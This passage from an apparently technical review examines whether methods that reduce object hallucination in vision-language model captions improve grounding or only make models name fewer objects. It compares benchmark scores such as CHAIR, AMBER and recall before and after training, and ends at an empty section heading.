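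Ordinary training can weaken this ability. Suppose that after some sentence the model gives the stop token a probability of 0.6, the word "In" 0.3 and all other words 0.1 together. If the training caption continues with "In", the loss is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20, and training can reduce it by making the stop token less probable. Yue and colleagues leave the stop token out of the calculation wherever the caption continues:

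$$
p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in V \setminus \{\text{stop}\}} e^{z_j}}
$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token $j$, $y$ is the correct next token and $V$ is the vocabulary. In the example, "In" now has a probability of $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ and a loss of 0.29, and lowering the stop token's score no longer reduces the loss. The method uses the ordinary loss where the caption ends, so the model still learns to stop there.

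They trained four models this way for one pass over LLaVA's 23,000 detailed captions:

| Model | Words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.6 → 79.7 | 50.0 → 40.2 | 15.4 → 12.3 | 77.1 → 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2 → 36.8 | 13.0 → 11.4 | 77.3 → 75.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4 → 27.0 | 13.8 → 13.2 | 64.8 → 57.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0 → 27.0 | 11.1 → 9.8 | 66.3 → 66.6 |

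This is a good tradeoff for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which made a fifth fewer wrong mentions and lost only 1.4 points of recall. The method also beat two cruder approaches, cutting every caption at a fixed fraction of its length and applying a length penalty, which either removed fewer hallucinations or lost more recall. The tradeoff is much worse for the original LLaVA. Its recall fell by almost 8 points while CHAIRi barely changed, so the text it dropped was almost as accurate as the text it kept.

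Yue and colleagues call the loss of recall a beneficial compromise because the models guess less. But only correct guesses count toward recall, so the loss means the models also make fewer correct guesses.

In another experiment, the researchers scored each training example by how much it would discourage the model from stopping, then trained the original LLaVA without the 20 percent that discouraged it most. The model wrote 45.5 words on average instead of 57.8, and CHAIRi fell from 13.8 to 10.6. Removing the 20 percent that discouraged stopping least raised the length to 100.6 words and CHAIRi to 18.9. The average caption length hardly differed between the two filtered datasets, so what the model learned about stopping did not come from caption length alone. The size of the improvement is doubtful, though, because removing a random 20 percent also lowered CHAIRi, to 11.8.

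These experiments show that the training data affects when a model stops, and that stopping sooner often removes more wrong names than right ones. They are less convincing evidence that the training captions describe more than the model can see. The new loss removes a pressure against stopping, so it would probably shorten descriptions even if the model could see everything in those captions.

A more recent method uses the image to decide where the description should end, without changing the model's weights. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, compare the probability of each sentence given the real image with its probability given a blank input. They keep the opening sentence and cut the description at the first later sentence that the image doesn't support strongly enough. On LLaVA-1.5, this halved CHAIRs, from 21.9 to 10.9, but lowered CHAIRi only from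 7.1 to 5.8. They judge the quality of the shortened descriptions by their similarity to COCO's reference captions. Those captions are single sentences, so this is a weak test of lost detail.

### Comparing models at the same length

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, correct hallucination rates for the length of the descriptions with a method called LeHaCE. It works as follows:

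1. Ask a model to describe the same images with several different instructions. Wei and colleagues used 25 instructions and 256 COCO images.
2. For each instruction $i$, record the average length of the descriptions in words, $\ell_i$, and their hallucination rate, $h_i$.
3. Fit a straight line through these points by least squares.
4. Read the model's rate off the line at a chosen length, and compare it with other models' rates at that length.

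The line is

$$
\text{LeHaCE}(\ell) = \beta\ell + \alpha, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}, \qquad \alpha = \bar h - \beta\bar\ell
$$

where $\bar\ell$ and $\bar h$ are the averages over instructions. The slope $\beta$ is a second score, which shows how fast the rate rises with length. Across the twelve models, the correlation between length and CHAIRi ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. These are four of the results:

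| Model | CHAIRi at 20 words | At 80 words | Rise per 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.4 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 3.4 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA | 7.2 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

InstructBLIP is the best of the twelve models at 20 words, but LLaVA does better than it beyond about 78 words, so the choice of length can reverse their ranking.

Because CHAIRi averages over the whole description, the slope also understates how unreliable the last words are. Suppose mentions grow in proportion to words, and a longer description is just a shorter one with more text added. The number of wrong mentions is then proportional to $\ell(\beta\ell+\alpha)$, and text added at length $\ell$ has an error rate of $2\beta\ell+\alpha$. For InstructBLIP at 80 words, that is about 22 percent, twice the average for the description.

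LeHaCE makes scores less dependent on the choice of instructions. When Wei and colleagues drew separate sets of five instructions, Qwen-VL's average CHAIRi varied by about 22 percent between sets, while its LeHaCE score varied by 8 percent. Three instructions are sometimes too few for LeHaCE to fit a reliable line.

They conclude that instructions affect hallucination only through length, but the data can't establish this. An instruction that asks for detail changes which objects the model names as well as how many words it writes. Hallucination would therefore probably correlate closely with length even if it were caused entirely by naming objects that are harder to identify.

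### Long descriptions of few objects

A length-matched comparison can show whether a model's lower error rate comes from writing fewer words. If two models both write 80 words and one makes half as many errors, the difference is not due to length. But word count is a poor measure of how many objects a model names.

In the six-object example, suppose the base model writes 90 words and names all six objects, while the trained model writes 90 words but names only the three for which its confidence is highest, and adds their colours and the mood of the scene. The share of wrong mentions falls from 21 to 6 percent. In a length-matched comparison, none of this drop would be attributed to brevity, even though the trained model recognises objects no better than the base model.

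Matching by length can also be unfair to a concise model. A model that drops filler might name in 50 words the same six objects that the base model names in a longer description. In its first 50 words, the base model may have named only three or four. The concise model could then look worse, even though it gives the reader the same information in less text.

The first problem occurs in real preference-trained models. On Lee's COCO images, RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions than LLaVA-1.5-7B (93 words against 90) but names fewer kinds of object in each (2.2 against 3.2). Controlling for length therefore explains none of RLAIF-V's improvement.

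## Published scores before and after training

Word counts are a poor guide to how many objects a model names, so the most useful published results report both a hallucination rate and object recall. Most of these come from AMBER, which scores the same captions for wrong objects (CHAIR), any error at all (Hal) and object recall (Cover).

### Scores on AMBER

Besides RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO, six other methods have suitable scores:

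- **mDPO**, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, adds a comparison between images to the DPO loss. It trains the model to favour the chosen response more with the real image than with a cropped copy.
- **PEA-DPO**, by Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, does the same with a masked copy. It tries 30 random masks and keeps the one that changes the image most according to CLIP.
- **HDPO**, by Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, has the model write the rejected responses under bad conditions: without the most important visual tokens, as a forced continuation of a long description, or after a misleading prompt.
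- **OPA-DPO**, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), adds a step so that the training responses are ones the model might have written itself.
- **CLIP-DPO**, from *CLIP-DPO* (2024), ranks captions by how well they match the image according to CLIP.
- **DA-DPO**, by Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, gives more weight to pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart.

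The rows for RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO use the scores in Feng and colleagues' comparison. None of the papers' AMBER tables includes caption length.

| Method | Base model | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.4 → 4.4 | 34.7 → 24.5 | 51.8 → 52.4 |
| mDPO | Bunny-3B | 9.8 → 4.9 | 64.9 → 37.7 | 75.6 → 67.4 |
| HDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6 → 3.3 | 35.1 → 15.8 | 51.8 → 50.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6 → 3.0 | 35.0 → 14.7 | 51.7 → 46.6 |
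| CHAIR-DPO | LLaVA-MORE-8B | 8.1 → 2.6 | 38.4 → 14.2 | 53.2 → 49.7 |
| PEA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 1.9 | 36.4 → 10.3 | 51.0 → 46.7 |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 3.0 | 36.4 → 16.2 | 51.0 → 50.4 |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 2.2 | 36.4 → 11.6 | 51.0 → 47.9 |
| CLIP-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 3.7 | 36.4 → 16.6 | 51.0 → 47.8 |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 4.3 | 36.4 → 28.0 | 51.0 → 57.4 |
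| DA-DPO | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8.4 → 7.0 | 70.4 → 51.8 | 74.8 → 64.1 |

Hal fell in every row, but Cover fell in nine and rose in two. Feng and colleagues think coverage fell because PEA-DPO makes the model slightly conservative, so it avoids uncertain claims and may overlook ambiguous details. Fu and colleagues see an inherent trade-off between coverage and hallucination. The mDPO paper calls its loss of coverage minor, although Bunny's Cover score fell by 8 points.

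These scores also allow a rough estimate of what each model stopped naming. Suppose the captions correctly name $C$ of every 100 annotated objects, and a share $h$ of all the objects they name is wrong. They then contain about $Ch/(1-h)$ wrong names per 100 annotated objects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is $51.0 \times 0.078/0.922$, or 4.3. After PEA-DPO it is 0.9. The model therefore dropped 3.4 wrong names and 4.3 correct ones. (These are approximations, because AMBER's CHAIR is an average over captions.)

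| Trained model | Wrong names dropped | Correct names lost | Correct names lost per wrong name dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| HDPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| PEA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| mDPO, Bunny-3B | 4.7 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| DA-DPO, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 2.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |

Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives about twelve correct names for each wrong one, so dropping names at random would remove about twelve correct names for each error removed. All the methods lose fewer than that, but the number varies widely. RLAIF-V loses almost none on this benchmark, although its recall on COCO falls by 12 points, so a small loss on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a small loss on another.

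Compagnoni and colleagues published a pair of captions that illustrates such a loss. Both describe a photograph of a woman painting a wall. LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption mentions a couch, a chair and two other people, and the researchers mark the chair and the people as invented. After CHAIR-DPO, the caption is 52 words long instead of 86, leaves out both errors and adds that the woman wears glasses. But it also leaves out the couch, which was not marked as an error, and the colour of the wall.

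### Why coverage rises for some models

Whether Cover rises or falls seems to depend partly on how detailed the base model's responses already are. Ordinary DPO on the BPO dataset raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's Cover from 51.0 to 58.4 but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 74.8 to 66.5. One plausible explanation is that training moves a model toward the level of detail in its training responses. CLIP-DPO's results fit this. Its training captions came from small MobileVLM models, whose Cover is about 39. Training on these captions lowered LLaVA-1.5's Cover by 3 points, while the MobileVLM models' Cover changed little or rose. The 3-billion-parameter MobileVLM's Cover rose from 38.7 to 41.5, and its Hal rose from 11.1 to 13.1.

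The training responses can't fully explain the drop in Cover, since Cover also falls with CHAIR-DPO, which trains on the model's own responses. CHAIR-DPO's ranking rule, which ignores omissions, is a likelier cause.

Differences in detail also make Hal hard to compare between models, as with GPT-4V and Qwen-VL. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a Hal of 75.1, about twice that of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its CHAIR is only slightly higher, at 9.5 against 7.8, and it names 78 percent of the annotated objects, compared with 51 percent for LLaVA.

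HDPO provides the best evidence in these papers that training can reduce hallucination without making a model say less. Fu and colleagues repeated the AMBER test with an instruction to answer in 800 words. The trained model's Cover was 54.7 and the base model's 54.4, so lower coverage can't explain why the trained model's Hal was less than half as high, at 21.4 against 45.1. Even with the 800-word instruction, the trained model named more objects and made fewer errors than the base model did with the ordinary prompt. HDPO's training included long, detailed captions by GPT-4V as chosen responses, which may be why the model kept its coverage in long answers.

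Feng and colleagues made a weaker argument for PEA-DPO. They compared it with OPA-DPO and DAMA, another preference-training method, on Object HalBench, a caption test based on COCO images. PEA-DPO had the lowest hallucination rates of the three, and its recall was 52.3 percent, against 43.3 for OPA-DPO and 54.5 for DAMA. The researchers concluded that PEA-DPO's improvement was not simply due to shorter responses. But they left out the base model, so the comparison doesn't show how much recall PEA-DPO lost.

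### Conflicting scores for HA-DPO

Published scores for the same trained model can differ by more than the effect of training. HA-DPO, applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, is the clearest case:

| Paper | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLIP-DPO* | 7.2 | 19.7 | 33.6 |
| *MDPO* | 6.7 | 30.9 | 49.8 |
| Fu and colleagues | 6.4 | 29.9 | 49.7 |

HA-DPO lowered the model's Cover score by about 17 points in one paper and about 2 in another. The results from Zhao and colleagues, who developed HA-DPO, can't resolve this difference because they didn't measure Cover. They used POPE, a general benchmark called MME, and their own measure of how many sentences contain a hallucination.

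Several papers copied their figures, so counting papers doesn't settle it either. The mDPO paper marks its HA-DPO row as taken from other work, and the same four AMBER scores appear in the tables of Compagnoni and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues take their HA-DPO row from *CLIP-DPO*. Fu and colleagues mark some rows as borrowed, but not this one, and their numbers differ slightly from everyone else's. They probably ran the test themselves, which makes a Cover of about 50 more credible.

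Results on the yes/no half of AMBER are another reason to doubt the 33.6. *CLIP-DPO* reports an accuracy of 68.3 percent for HA-DPO on these questions, with a precision of 68.1 and a recall of 98.4, which implies that the model gave the same answer to about 96 percent of them. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 75.2 for HA-DPO. The two papers report similar accuracies for the base model, 72.0 and 71.7, so the discrepancy seems specific to HA-DPO.

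The trained model probably still worked properly, since *CLIP-DPO* also reports normal scores for it on POPE and on image classification. Its caption scores seem to result from responses being cut short. By the same estimate as before, the model lost about ten correct names for each wrong one, which is close to the ratio of correct to wrong names in the base model's captions. A different prompt or a tighter length limit could have this effect, but *CLIP-DPO* doesn't explain the result.

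The published scores for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 have a similar problem. The mDPO and PEA-DPO papers both give it the same four AMBER scores before training as the 7B model, including a Hal of 36.4 and a Cover of 51.0, probably because someone copied the wrong row. Fu and colleagues report a Hal of 31.0 and a Cover of 52.0 for the 13B model, and Qiu and colleagues report 33.9 and 52.4.

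The choice of baseline changes how good some methods look. Both papers list RLHF-V under the 13B model, with a Hal of 25.1 and a Cover of 46.1. RLHF-V lowers Hal by 11 points and Cover by 5 compared with the apparently copied baseline, but lowers both by about 6 compared with Fu and colleagues' baseline. Comparisons are safest when the same group tested both models with the same settings.

### Methods that don't retrain the model

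Fazli and colleagues made this kind of controlled comparison for six methods that intervene while the model generates text. VCD and M3ID compare the model's predictions from the original image with its predictions from a distorted or weakened visual input, and favour words that depend on the image. AGLA and CAAC adjust which parts of the image the model attends to. CEI and AFTER change the model's internal activations. CAAC and CEI are the group's own methods.

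They tested the methods on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT (another name for LLaVA-1.6). These are some of the results on 500 COCO images:

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT CHAIRs | Recall | Tokens | LLaVA-1.5 CHAIRs | Recall | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 64.7 | 173 | 46.6 | 79.6 | 88 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 171 | 53.8 | 80.0 | 102 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 190 | 56.2 | 82.2 | 94 |
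| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 152 | 38.2 | 74.4 | 78 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 140 | 31.0 | 68.6 | 75 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 173 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 101 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 216 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 97 |

The correlation between CHAIRs and recall was 0.73 on LLaVA-NeXT, and the correlation between Hal and Cover was 0.70 on AMBER. Each is based on only seven points, so the 95 percent confidence intervals run from slightly below zero to about 0.95. But the COCO scores for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP give correlations of 0.90 and 0.79, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

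The correlation doesn't mean that every reduction in errors lowers recall. Part of the correlation comes from VCD and M3ID, which increased errors and, in most cases, recall. CAAC and CEI kept LLaVA-NeXT's recall almost unchanged while shortening its captions. However, they reduced the number of flawed captions by only 15 and 12 out of 500, respectively, and CEI slightly raised the share of wrong mentions. On LLaVA-1.5, both methods removed many more errors but lowered recall by 5 and 11 points, respectively.

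Fazli and colleagues attribute CAAC's and CEI's gains on LLaVA-1.5 entirely to risk suppression, their term for making fewer claims. Their AMBER results don't fully support this, because CAAC lowered Hal from 31.3 to 23.0 while Cover fell only from 48.7 to 48.3. AFTER raised Cover to 51.4 with a slightly lower Hal, but that result is less convincing because part of AFTER was trained on AMBER.

*SAVAA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a more recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It introduces a method that increases attention to the image as the model writes, and compares it with three others. The method lowered Hal from 59.2 to 51.3 and Cover from 73.6 to 72.1. Across the five versions of the model, including the unmodified one, Hal and Cover have a correlation of 0.97. The versions with fewer flawed captions generally name fewer objects, though the loss of coverage is small.

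### Results on MMStar

If these methods improved grounding, they might also help with other visual tasks. Fazli and colleagues tested this with MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions selected so that a model needs the image to answer them. It has 250 questions in each of six categories, including fine-grained perception, logical reasoning and mathematics.

No method raised the overall score on more than one of the three models. The changes ranged from −0.7 to +1.6 points on LLaVA-NeXT, from −1.5 to +0.5 on LLaVA-1.5 and from −3.7 to +1.8 on InstructBLIP. Scores for fine-grained perception fell in 14 of 18 cases and rose by more than a point in only two, although better grounding should help most in that category.

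The consistent direction of the changes matters more than any single change, because with 250 questions an accuracy of 30 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and many of the changes could be noise. Some categories are also too hard for these models to be informative. Random guessing among four options would get 25 percent, and AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score from 19.6 to 26.0 percent and lowered its science and technology score from 25.2 to 14.8. AGLA's code also picks words at random by default, while the unmodified models always chose the most probable word, which may explain some of AGLA's changes.

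These results are good evidence that a model can hallucinate fewer objects in captions without its vision improving in general, but weaker evidence that the methods damage vision. Fazli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only 7B models, used default settings without tuning them for each model, and did not include preference training. They present risk suppression as a description of the scores, not as an explanation of how each method works.

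### Would saying less have been enough?

Similarly, the scores for preference-trained models don't show whether the models recognize objects better or just name fewer of them. PEA-DPO lost about 1.3 correct names for each wrong name it dropped, so nearly half of the dropped names were wrong. In the earlier example with six objects, a model that stops after four names instead of six loses 1.2 correct names for each error it avoids, without recognizing objects any better. If the names PEA-DPO dropped were the base model's least reliable ones, omission alone could explain its result.

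Losing only 1.3 correct object names for each error removed would be more impressive if the base model's uncertain names were usually right. Wei and colleagues' data suggest that about 22 percent of the objects InstructBLIP adds around the 80th word are wrong, so stopping there would remove three or four correct names per error. A trained model that lost only 1.3 would do better than that. But this estimate is for another model on another benchmark, and the before-and-after tables don't include the equivalent for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER.

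In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), preference training lowered Hal from 35.9 to between 25.1 and 26.9 across four models, and Cover from 51.7 to between 49.6 and 50.4. The paper says these results are consistent with a trade-off but do not prove its cause. It suggests comparing the captions image by image to separate corrected errors from omitted objects. This comparison still would not show how far the base model's errors would have fallen if it had given up the same amount of recall without preference training.

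## Comparing models at equal object recall

Lee measured how much the base model's errors fall when it names fewer of the objects, without preference training. Lee made LLaVA-1.5-7B end its descriptions earlier, until it named the same share of the objects as a trained model, and then compared the two models' error rates.

### The four trained models

Lee took RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO as their developers released them and asked each for a detailed description of 500 COCO images. The program always picked the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding. These are the scores before any matching:

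| Model | CHAIRi | Distinct-object rate | Object recall | Words | Categories named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 26.4 | 80.5 | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 7.3 | 65.1 | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 11.4 | 66.0 | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 21.5 | 76.2 | 84 | 2.8 |

All four models make fewer errors and name fewer objects, but their captions stay long. The loss of recall is easy to miss in the original papers. For example, in the main results for CSR, Zhou and colleagues reported that CHAIRi fell from 14.9 to 6.0 but didn't report object recall, which Lee found to be 14 points lower.

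Lee also tested POVID but left it out because it didn't lose recall, so these four models can't be used to estimate how often preference training lowers recall. Leaving POVID out didn't hide a success, since its CHAIRi was 13.7, hardly better than the base model's.

### The stopping curve

At every step, Lee adds a constant $b$, the end-of-sequence bias, to the model's score for the stop token. If the best next word scores 2 higher than the stop token at the end of a sentence, any bias of 2 or more ends the caption there.

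One ordinary caption is enough to work out the effect of every positive bias. Let $\ell_t(v)$ be the log-probability of token $v$ at step $t$ of that caption. The lead of the best other token over the stop token is

$$
g_t = \max_{v \neq \text{stop}} \ell_t(v) - \ell_t(\text{stop})
$$

With bias $b$, the caption ends at the first step where $g_t \le b$. Before that step, another token still scores higher than the stop token, and the bias doesn't change the order of the other tokens. The shortened caption is therefore always the beginning of the caption the model would have written without the bias.

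Suppose a caption has four sentences, and the leads after them are 6, 3, 1 and −0.5. Without a bias, the caption ends after the fourth sentence, where the stop token is ahead. A bias of 2 ends it after the third sentence, and a bias of 4 ends it after the second. Lee checked the shortcut by running the model with each of five biases on 16 images, and every caption matched. The shortcut works only for greedy decoding, because if the program picks tokens at random, each bias needs its own run.

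Each bias gives the base model one recall and one hallucination rate, and together these points form the stopping curve, a measured version of the rows in the six-object example. The cuts fall at different lengths because the stop token's score depends partly on how much of the image the text has already described. Yue and colleagues plotted a similar curve in 2024 by varying a length penalty. Lee adds a comparison between each trained model and the point on the curve with the same recall.

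### Gain at equal recall

Let $H$ be a model's hallucination rate and $R$ its recall, with $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\pi$ for the trained one. Let $S_0(r)$ be the base model's hallucination rate at the point on its stopping curve where recall is $r$. Then

$$
\Delta_{\text{raw}} = H(\pi_0) - H(\pi), \qquad \Delta_{S} = S_0(R(\pi)) - H(\pi), \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{S}}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}
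$$

The raw gain, $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$, is the difference papers usually report. $\Delta_S$ is the gain at equal recall. The stopping share, $s$, is the fraction of the raw gain that the base model reproduces by stopping earlier.

RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi by 11.00 points, from 14.39 to 3.39. When the base model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIRi is 7.65, which is still 4.26 points worse than RLAIF-V's. Stopping early therefore accounts for 61 percent of the 11.00-point drop ($1 - 4.26/11.00$).

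A bias chosen on the same images as the comparison would partly fit chance features of those images. Lee therefore chose it on one half of the images and compared the models on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated this for five random splits. Lee also ran the whole comparison on a second set of 500 COCO images and on AMBER, where CHAIR and Cover replace CHAIRi and recall. The brackets give 95 percent intervals:

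| Model | Images | Raw gain | Gain at equal recall | Stopping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | COCO, first set | 11.00 | 4.26 [2.62, 6.08] | 61% [48, 74] |
| RLAIF-V | COCO, second set | 11.86 | 4.99 [3.53, 6.43] | 58% |
| RLAIF-V | AMBER | 4.46 | 3.58 [2.57, 4.57] | 20% [6, 37] |
| CHAIR-DPO | COCO, first set | 10.49 | 2.39 [0.97, 4.13] | 77% [63, 90] |
| CHAIR-DPO | COCO, second set | 11.84 | 4.61 [3.10, 6.11] | 61% |
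| CHAIR-DPO | AMBER | 4.39 | 1.56 [0.92, 2.30] | 64% [50, 77] |
| CSR | COCO, first set | 8.90 | 1.28 [−0.03, 2.75] | 86% [72, 100] |
| CSR | COCO, second set | 9.62 | 2.46 [1.10, 3.58] | 74% |
| CSR | AMBER | 3.09 | −0.10 [−0.70, 0.55] | 103% [84, 127] |
| HA-DPO | COCO, first set | 2.32 | −1.49 [−4.40, 1.30] | 164% [−432, 897] |
| HA-DPO | COCO, second set | 4.18 | 1.09 [−0.39, 3.06] | 74% |
| HA-DPO | AMBER | 0.89 | −0.14 [−1.04, 0.68] | 115% [45, 469] |

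On COCO, stopping early reproduces more than half of the raw gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO keep a clear gain at equal recall on all three image sets. CSR keeps none on AMBER, where stopping early reproduces slightly more than 100 percent of its raw gain because the base model does marginally better than CSR at the same Cover.

CSR's result on the first COCO set is borderline. Lee first processed the base model's images in batches of 32. When he repeated the run in batches of 16, the interval became 0.16 to 2.82, which excludes zero. Batch size affects how the processor rounds numbers, and this can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses.

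HA-DPO has no measurable gain at equal recall on any of the three sets. Its stopping share on the first set is too uncertain to interpret because the formula divides by a small, uncertain raw gain.

A model's stopping share depends on the benchmark. RLAIF-V's share is much lower on AMBER than on COCO because its Cover falls by only 1.8 points on AMBER. The base model can match that Cover by stopping only slightly earlier, which lowers the base model's CHAIR from 7.5 to 6.6. AMBER's list of objects is wider than COCO's, so RLAIF-V may mostly drop objects that COCO counts.

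Comparing models at equal recall can also reveal differences between methods with similar raw gains. On the first COCO set, RLAIF-V's raw gain is only 0.5 points larger than CHAIR-DPO's, but its gain at equal recall is 1.9 points larger (interval 0.3 to 3.4). The difference at equal recall is only 0.4 points on the second set, which makes the advantage less convincing. It is clearest on AMBER, at 2.0 points (interval 1.0 to 2.9).

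### Repeated mentions at equal recall

Matching recall makes the models name the same share of the real objects, but CHAIRi also counts repeated mentions. The trained models write longer captions than the shortened base model and mention objects more often. Lee reports most of these figures for the first COCO set, and multiplying mentions by CHAIRi gives the number of wrong mentions per caption. Each cell gives the trained model first and the base model at the same recall second:

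| Model | CHAIRi | Captions with an error | Mentions per caption | Wrong mentions per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 / 7.7 | 14.8% / 22.4% | 5.5 / 4.6 | 0.19 / 0.35 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 / 6.3 | 14.0% / 18.6% | 5.9 / 4.2 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| CSR | 5.5 / 6.8 | 21.0% / 20.0% | 6.2 / 4.3 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 / 10.6 | 38.6% / 34.6% | 7.2 / 5.8 | 0.87 / 0.61 |

At the same recall, CHAIR-DPO's CHAIRi is 38 percent lower than the base model's, but CHAIR-DPO makes only about 13 percent fewer wrong mentions per caption. Much of the CHAIRi advantage that remains at equal recall comes from repeating real objects, which lowers the share of mentions that are wrong. CSR has a lower CHAIRi than the shortened base model, but it makes slightly more wrong mentions, and slightly more of its captions contain an error.

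RLAIF-V keeps much more of its advantage at equal recall. It makes about half as many wrong mentions, and about a third fewer of its captions contain an error. CHAIR-DPO also has fewer captions with errors, so some of its improvement is probably real. These comparisons have no uncertainty intervals, and the differences for CSR are small enough to be noise.

### Why matching length gives a different answer

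Lee also used the end-of-sequence bias to match word count instead of recall. Matching word count reproduced only 11 to 24 percent of the raw gain for CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO, and none of it for RLAIF-V, whose captions are already longer than the base model's.

The results differ because the trained models name fewer objects per word. Shortening the base model's captions from 90 words to 78 matches CHAIR-DPO's length, and the captions still name most of the objects they did before. Matching CHAIR-DPO's recall requires shortening them to about 48 words. Across the four models, captions after training are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as base captions with the same recall.

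RLAIF-V is the most extreme case, perhaps because Yu and colleagues kept the preferred and rejected responses almost equal in length, so training did not reward shorter responses.

In another test, Lee cut each base caption to the length of the trained model's caption for the same image. On the first COCO set, this reproduced 6 percent of the gain for RLAIF-V, 19 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 28 percent for CSR. When Lee instead cut the captions to the same number of object mentions, this reproduced 52 to 57 percent. Most of the difference between the length-matched and recall-matched results therefore comes from how many objects the captions mention.

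A shared length limit is an even weaker control. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) modifies some of LLaVA's attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. The average caption shrinks from 61 words to 30, and recall falls from 78 to 70 percent. To test whether shorter captions explained the lower hallucination rate, the researchers limited both versions to 64 tokens. Under that limit, the share of flawed captions was still lower for the modified model, at 21.5 percent compared with 28.0 for the base model. But the limit only shortened the base model's captions to about 50 words, and the modified model's captions remained shorter, so the test did not equalize length or recall.

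### Why set-level F1 barely changes

Training also makes little difference to the set-level F1, which counts each object once per caption. These are the changes from the base model, with 95 percent intervals:

| Model | COCO, first set | COCO, second set |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | +1.8 [−0.01, 4.0] | +0.5 [−1.3, 2.2] |
| HA-DPO | +0.4 [−1.0, 1.9] | +1.2 [−0.2, 2.4] |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.4 [−2.4, 1.8] | −0.5 [−2.4, 1.3] |
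| CSR | −1.2 [−3.1, 0.9] | −2.0 [−3.9, −0.2] |

No model improves significantly, and CSR does significantly worse on the second set. On AMBER, RLAIF-V scores about the same on a similar measure, and the other three score lower.

RLAIF-V is an example of a large drop in errors that raises F1 only slightly. On the first set, its precision rises from 73.6 to 92.6 and its recall falls from 80.5 to 68.4. The simple average of the two rises by about 3.5 points, but F1 rises by only 1.8 because it is a harmonic mean, which is lowered by a gap between the two numbers.

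F1 also barely changes when the base model stops earlier. On the second set, the full base captions have a recall of 80.1 and a precision of 73.1. Stopping earlier can lower recall to 70.4 and raise precision to 83.6, but F1 is about 76.5 in both cases. A model that only leaves things out should therefore have a flat F1, but a flat F1 doesn't rule out some improvement in grounding.

Giving precision more weight doesn't solve this problem. With F0.5, the score THRONE uses, the same early stopping raises the base model from about 74 to 81, and RLAIF-V scores about 85. A reader who saw only the rise from 74 to 85 would credit all of it to training, although early stopping alone reproduces most of it.

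The result also depends on how precision counts repeated mentions of an object. When Lee calculated F1 from CHAIRi, F1 fell on the first set by 2.9 points for RLAIF-V, 5.3 for CHAIR-DPO and 5.2 for CSR, and all three intervals excluded zero. The base model repeats real objects so often that its precision by this measure is already 86 percent, which limits how much a gain in precision can offset the lost recall.

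### What the stopping share can and can't establish

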